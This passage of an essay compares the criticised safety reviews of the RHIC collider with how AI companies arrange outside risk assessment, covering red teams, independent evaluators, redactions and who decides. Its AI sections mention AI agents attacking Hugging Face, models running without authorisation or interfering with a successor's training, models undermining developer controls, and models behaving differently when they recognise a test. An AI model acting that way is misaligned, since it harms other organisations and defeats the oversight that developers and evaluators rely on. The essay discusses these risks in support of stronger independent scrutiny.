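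Kent's criticism of the first version itself contained an error. The reviewers had calculated how many dangerous strangelets would have survived on the Moon if RHIC were to make one in its lifetime, and the bound on the risk is roughly one divided by that number. They found 10,000 for iron collisions at RHIC's energy and 50,000 for gold and similar nuclei at a lower energy, which gives limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000. Kent swapped the two cases and doubled the weaker limit to 1 in 5,000. Johnson (2009) repeated the wrong figure in *The Black Hole Case*. He later tried to derive it, could not, and wrote to Kent, who posted a correction in July 2015. The correct limit of 1 in 10,000 still allows up to 600,000 expected deaths.

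Kent thought the revision was an adequate scientific response but was troubled by how little the public heard of it. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt by the reviewers or the laboratory to seek new authorisation, or to tell the press that the case had changed significantly. In October 2002 Brookhaven's website still linked to the first version, and Johnson found that a page there still cited the 1999 report in January 2016. This may have been mere neglect, but the laboratory was directing the public to claims that the reviewers had withdrawn.

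All the physicists' mistakes about what the bounds meant, including the CERN theorists' claim that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, made the collider look safer. That fits Calogero's charge, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. Kent suspected the Brookhaven reviewers of "some surprising confusion", and people who are already sure of a conclusion tend to check the arguments for it less carefully.

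Calogero also complained about *Nature*. By his account, the journal refused the CERN theorists' paper because the topic was not of sufficient general interest, but asked to be told if it was published elsewhere, because *Nature* might then publish a comment. The comment, by Glashow and Wilson, appeared on 9 December 1999, a week before the date on the issue of *Physics Letters B* that carried the paper. It repeated the Brookhaven argument about the Moon and left out the CERN theorists' objection to it. The refusal looked to Calogero like an attempt to manage public opinion. Journals reject papers for many reasons, but it is odd to reject one for lack of general interest and then publish a comment on the same topic. *Physics Letters B* accepted the paper one day after the theorists submitted it, which left little time to check a long chain of calculations.

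### The case for candour

Calogero understood why scientists are tempted to deny a risk flatly. He believed that only a flat denial can calm people who fear the end of the world, but that scientists should avoid flat denials in their papers because doubt is part of their method. An honest paper may therefore alarm people, who may then block research that would have benefited them. He offered no evidence that only flat denials work, though reporters did lose interest in RHIC after the reassuring papers came out.

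Surprisingly, Calogero thought it acceptable for laboratories to exaggerate their results a little and play down the dangers in their publicity, especially if they left this to professional publicists. He objected to obfuscation in scientific analyses. This distinction is hard to maintain. Marburger's "no chance" of disaster came in a press release, so Calogero might have tolerated it, but far more people will have read the press release than the papers.

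He gave two reasons for never obfuscating, even in a good cause. The first was that mistakes survive when nobody argues about them openly. Military secrecy had suppressed debate about the effects of radiation on soldiers and civilians, and eminent scientists can be badly wrong even without secrecy. Ernest Rutherford, the foremost nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the prospect of nuclear power as "moonshine". Open argument had already improved the case for RHIC. The CERN theorists found the weakness in the argument about the Moon, and Kent and Wagner found one in the argument about supernovae.

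The other reason is trust. If people discover that scientists shade the truth to prevent alarm, they will rightly stop believing them. Decisions about dangerous research would then pass to "demagogues or charlatans or, at best, incompetent generalists". Calogero wanted scientists to keep the main influence over such decisions, so he thought candour served their interest as well as the public's. Kent shared the worry about trust, and added that physicists had been applying their own standards of acceptable risk, which might differ from those of the public or of risk experts.

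The physicist Joseph Kapusta, who published a history of accelerator scares in 2008, put more hope in better communication between scientists and the public. Better communication would help with unreasonable fears but would not have helped with the first Brookhaven review, which was easy to understand but wrong about its own limits.

### Blue teams and red teams

Calogero's main practical proposal was to appoint two teams of experts. A blue team would assess the risk as objectively as it could, while a red team would make a genuine effort to prove the experiment dangerous, using only sound science. The blue team could then reply that the red team had relied on too many far-fetched assumptions or defined "dangerous" too broadly, and the decision-maker would hear both sides. He understood that nuclear power stations were already assessed in a similar way, with the builder organising one team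 and the licensing authority the other. A red team would also be more likely to notice a danger everyone else had overlooked. In his view, all the RHIC papers were the work of blue teams.

Kent also wanted a devil's advocate, because the way scientists usually filter ideas is badly suited to finding catastrophes. Researchers often drop an idea that has at best a 1% chance of being right, and they rarely take seriously a scenario that needs two or three such ideas. This saves time in everyday research, but a catastrophe is likely to depend on just such a combination.

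Busza and colleagues objected that this kind of reasoning has no natural end. Someone who allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions" can escape any limit that observation sets, and Busza's group thought their critics had come close to breaking the laws of physics to do so. Calogero partly agreed. He wanted worst-case assumptions only "within reason", and he gave the blue team the job of objecting when the red team went too far. But somebody still has to judge what is reasonable, so the choice of experts matters a great deal.

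He admitted that the choice would be difficult, because the people who know most about an experiment are often the most eager to see its results. The problem is worse for the largest machines. Johnson notes CERN's boast that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and suggests that every possible expert witness has a stake in the Large Hadron Collider, whether a career in physics or a fear of being swallowed by a black hole. A red team would help somewhat, because even experts who want the experiment to go ahead would have a professional reason to look for faults.

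Calogero also wanted laboratories to invest adequately in assessing the risk before they had spent so much that cancelling would be painfully wasteful. The RHIC review came when the machine was nearly ready. Kent and Wagner then served as an unofficial red team, but the reviewers published their revised version only weeks before the first collisions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, made a blunter version of the public-relations charge in 2008, when he compared the Brookhaven review with the Los Alamos report on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Johnson quotes him as calling the review "a work of public relations", because everyone knew in advance what it was supposed to conclude, whereas real analysis begins with curiosity. (He added that accelerators did not worry him personally.) The two documents do differ in tone. According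 to Kent, the Los Alamos physicists thought that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was therefore highly desirable. The Brookhaven reviewers saw no reason for delay. But the comparison is not quite fair. The Los Alamos report was secret, so the physicists had no public to reassure, and they wrote it up in 1946, after several bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere.

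### Who should decide

American taxpayers paid for RHIC, and American institutions would have settled any dispute over it. Since the whole planet was supposedly at risk, Calogero asked whether it was fair that everyone else had no say. It was less clear who would decide for CERN, which lies on the border between France and Switzerland. He had heard a rumour, which he could not confirm, that the French authorities would have the last word, supposedly because the Swiss might hold a referendum. France's record did not entirely reassure him. President Mitterrand had set up an independent committee on major risks, which examined a plan to run a high-speed railway close to a nuclear power station. Soon afterwards the government abolished the committee with one line in a budget bill.

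Even so, he preferred to let CERN decide about its own experiments. This is in tension with his principle about conflicts of interest. The two are compatible if outsiders assess the risk and the laboratory then decides whether to take it, but a laboratory that has already built the machine will find it hard not to run it.

Johnson argues that agencies should not have the final say, but shows that in the United States they largely do. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for Brookhaven, regulates the safety of its own research. Under this arrangement, the department and its predecessors buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes and injected unwitting people with plutonium. In the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees commercial nuclear power, recommended that it also regulate the department's facilities to remove the conflict of interest, but the plan stalled.

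The courts offer little help. The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents to them. It allows claims for injury, but only for compensation afterwards, which would be useless if a collider destroyed the world. Environmental law requires agencies to examine the harm a project might do, but judges check only that they have done so, not whether the risk is acceptable. Wagner sued over RHIC in San Francisco and again in New York, and neither case led to a ruling on that question. A later suit in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider failed for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in both its host countries.

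Johnson also points to a double standard. American regulators often act against a product or pollutant that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, yet a government laboratory started RHIC after its reviewers had described an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as comfortable. The two figures aren't directly comparable, which weakens the contrast. The regulators' threshold applies to estimated risks, while the reviewers' figure is an upper bound, which they also supported with theory. But it is fair to ask why the laboratory could choose its own standard.

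Johnson's solution is to let judges review such experiments without deferring to the agency. He thinks an agency should not rule on the dangers of its own research, just as a judge who owns part of a company cannot hear its case. For cases about the Large Hadron Collider, he proposed that courts ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might be faulty, and whether the assessors might have been credulous, neglectful or influenced by bias. A judge could investigate much of this without settling the physics.

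These judges would be the generalists whom Calogero distrusted. The history of RHIC gives some support both to using generalists and to his distrust of them. A law professor caught the error in Kent's figures, more than a decade after Kent made it. But it took people who knew the physics to see that the supernova argument did not cover short-lived strangelets. Courts could probably force a laboratory to answer its critics, but they could not replace a red team.

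In February 2014 Johnson and Michael Baram publicly urged a federal advisory committee to consider whether RHIC needed a new safety review. The original reviewers had assumed ten years of gold collisions. Brookhaven had since run the machine for longer, upgraded it to produce many times more collisions, and added copper and uranium. The laboratory had told the two men in January that the programme was safe because collisions so far had caused "no issue". Johnson replied that a strangelet might take many years to consume the Earth. Uranium collisions could also, in principle, make heavier strangelets than the reviewers had needed to consider, because two uranium nuclei contain about 476 nucleons, compared with 394 in two gold nuclei. The theoretical case against strangelets would probably have covered uranium too, but as of 2016 nobody had produced a new assessment.

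CERN did update its safety case. A first study group reported in 2003, and most of its six members, including Madsen, came from other institutions. The 2008 report appeared less than three months before the Large Hadron Collider started. Four of its five authors, John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, were theorists at CERN, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside scientists, then reviewed and endorsed the report. This was more checking than RHIC had received, but the committee also advises CERN on which research to pursue, and neither group's task was to try to prove the collider dangerous. The timing was also no better than at Brookhaven, since by then, as Johnson describes, nearly all of CERN's research centred on the new machine.

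## How far the critique applies to AI companies

Calogero did not mention artificial intelligence in his essay, but other writers have compared AI companies with the physicists of the atomic age. One of them is Max Tegmark, who helped find the flaw in RHIC's safety case in 2005. In 2025, according to the news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he and three of his MIT students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer gave Tegmark's own estimate as 90%. He argued that companies needed to do more than say "we feel good about it", and that if several of them calculated the figure in the same way, this would create political pressure for safety measures.

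The name "Compton constant" is awkward because, by Bethe's account, Compton made up his number, and an AI company could make up its own. Calogero also wanted a figure for the overall risk, but one based on serious analysis.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025), compares the choice to a taxi ride. The driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas most of humanity had no say over RHIC and has none over AI companies.

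Neither comparison depends on Calogero, so applying his demands to AI companies is an inference. It is reasonable because the companies also assess a danger that they themselves might create for everyone.

### Assessors without a stake

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman made a similar promise after AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

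In October Anthropic gave this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors, and two of them have published their terms in some detail.

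| Assessor | Access | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can remove certain categories of information, and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
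| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions and bars results about models it uses only internally |

OpenAI's terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that conversations matter because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms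 it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments yet exist, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Money is another possible source of bias. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, to test its models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither existed yet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists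 independence, including having no equity in the company being evaluated, among an evaluator's requirements. Accenture may meet that condition, but it could still lose Anthropic as a large customer and supplier.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work.

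In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) says outright that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. He also considers METR too small for the job.

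Social ties are a weakness, though a milder one than the RHIC reviewers' own interest in the experiment. METR's staff would not lose an experiment if Anthropic stopped training a model, but they might lose their access if they annoyed the company, and that pressure could be strong.

### What a challenge changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing AI has had to Calogero's red team. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In February 2026 it argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used its model Claude Opus 4.6, that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from the model automating research and development in any field.

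In May, a METR (2026) review found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research well before being able to do all of it. With only the report to go on, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

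METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, for two other reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research, and since the model's release nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any key field. The second reason resembles the argument that RHIC must have been safe because it ran without disaster. It is stronger, because a model able to automate a whole field would probably have shown it in ordinary use, whereas a collider disaster would come without warning. But this evidence came only after Anthropic had released the model.

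Much as at Brookhaven, the critics accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An earlier exchange, about a report on whether the same model might sabotage the company's work, had gone similarly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the February version of that report and a changed version from 3 March. Readers could follow these revisions more easily than those at Brookhaven, where the reviewers credited a serious objection only to "others". METR published its reviews of both versions of each report, with an appendix on the differences, and for the May review it directed readers to the original.

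METR was still trying to reach a balanced judgement rather than to prove the model dangerous. Apollo Research's method is closer to what Calogero had in mind. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' controls and that reasoning about doing so would be detectable.

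This partly answers Busza and colleagues' objection in the RHIC review that a determined critic can always get around a limit by assuming implausible enough physics. A critic who disproves one of the developer's own claims doesn't need far-fetched assumptions. But the developer's claims can leave out a danger nobody has thought of, which was one of Calogero's reasons for wanting a red team.

### Candour and secrecy

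AI companies have also published more reassuring accounts than their private evidence supported. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

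The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out the doubt. That omission matters because AI that speeds up its own development could leave people less time to notice and correct a mistake. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

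It counts in Anthropic's favour that it let METR publish that disagreement. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the removal and to list, in general terms, the important evidence it could not discuss.

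This secrecy has a safety rationale as well as a commercial one, since publishing a way to speed up AI research might make the danger worse. But the secrecy also prevents the open argument that Calogero thought essential for catching mistakes. Kent and Wagner found the gap in the supernova argument by reading published papers, for which they didn't need Brookhaven's permission. Someone who suspects that METR has misread Anthropic's private figures has no way to check.

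Redactions need not do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from a few exceptions noted in the report, METR found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Calogero was willing to let publicists polish a laboratory's press releases but not its scientific analyses. By that standard, the arrangement under which METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June was worse, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post before it could be published. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. The review may have removed nothing, but readers cannot tell whether it did.

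Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, provided the delay has a firm limit.

### Review before commitment

The RHIC review came when the machine was almost ready, and a test of a finished AI model comes similarly late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before anyone outside uses it, for instance by running without authorisation on the company's computers or interfering with the training of its successor.

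The new assessments cover an earlier stage of development. Apollo will examine training as well as finished models, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. But OpenAI has described that run as its largest "to date", so the company has already started or finished it. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models came out in November.

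OpenAI came closer to Calogero's demand when it kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold while continuing smaller-scale training and tests. This resembles the cautious first round of experiments that Kent wanted at RHIC. The step was limited because other research, training and products continued, and OpenAI itself decided when to take it.

AI companies have more chances than Brookhaven had to time a safety review well. RHIC had only one first run, whereas a company trains a series of models and can review each before starting the next. But a review of one model may soon be out of date, particularly if AI is also speeding up the research.

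### Who decides about AI

Calogero cared less about which institution made the final decision than about whether it was able and willing to judge the risk objectively. In AI, the companies largely make that decision. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's assessments partly because the company arranged them voluntarily. But a company can withdraw voluntary arrangements, and Gyges complains that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners act with a regulator's legal powers.

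Legislators have so far asked more for disclosure than for outside judgement. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. As signed, it did not require them to involve outsiders. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further but is voluntary. Signatories promise independent outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with exceptions that include cases where a company searches properly but can't find a qualified evaluator.

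Transluce can take a dispute with OpenAI over access or redactions to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, is separate from the researchers who trained the model but is still part of OpenAI's structure. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic has promised to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

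### Where the comparison breaks down

The physicists had far better evidence than AI developers do. Even where their theory of quarks was weak, it belonged to a framework that decades of experiments had tested, and similar collisions had occurred many times in nature. Advanced AI has no such natural record from which to derive an equivalent of the lunar or supernova bounds, so developers have to extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones.

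An AI model can also react to the test. Apollo and OpenAI have shown that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test is a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere, much as the Moon's survival was a poor guide to the safety of RHIC. But physicists could at least calculate how the speeds of strangelets would differ between the Moon and RHIC.

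The suspected risks also differ greatly in size. The supernova bound for RHIC was about two in a hundred million over ten years. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of human extinction from AI. That is at least five million times the RHIC figure, and it is an estimate of the actual risk, not an upper bound, so by Calogero's reasoning it is cause for real concern. But Calogero meant an estimate calculated from theory, and nobody can derive Hubinger's figure or Tegmark's 90% from a tested theory of how AI systems behave. Both are informed judgements, and other experts give far lower estimates.

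If the risk is anything like 10%, the details of the collider debate hardly matter, because no plausible standard would accept it, whether Calogero's one in a trillion a year or Compton's three in a million. The practical question is then whether the risk is that high. A red team can help answer it, and so can a team that tries to show that the fears are exaggerated, though there was little need for the second kind at RHIC.

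Competition makes it harder for an AI company to act on a warning. If Brookhaven had cancelled RHIC, the danger would have ended, at least until CERN began similar collisions. If an AI company stopped, its rivals would continue, and it can argue that a less careful one would take its place. Each company also adds to the total risk. If five companies each independently ran a 1% risk of catastrophe, to use invented figures, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5%. Calogero expected large projects to be careful, but he was thinking of publicly funded laboratories, not companies competing for customers and investment.

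Calogero's complaint about candour applies less neatly to AI companies. He worried that scientists would play down a danger to avoid alarming people, whereas some AI developers publicise it. Amodei has called on the industry to slow down, and his first concern is AI's growing role in building its successors. Critics may read such warnings as promotion, since a technology that could end the world must be powerful. The warnings could still be true, though, and a call to slow down seems a poor way to attract customers. But a company can be frank about the danger of AI in general and still describe its own models in reassuring terms, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests.

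The developers' best argument for doing much of the assessment themselves is that outsiders lack the knowledge and access to do it well. Anthropic notes that evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and that it cannot publish everything they would need to see. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, adds that the software around a model can change its abilities, so an evaluator who tests only the model may miss a danger. Testing the whole system is expensive, and reproducing a result may require the model's internal parameters, which companies often keep secret.

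The argument that insiders are best placed to judge the risks is stronger for AI companies than it was for RHIC, where any competent physicist could read the papers. But it supports giving outsiders more access, not leaving the judgement to the company. Keeping those outsiders independent is harder, because they would work in the company's offices and need its permission to stay.
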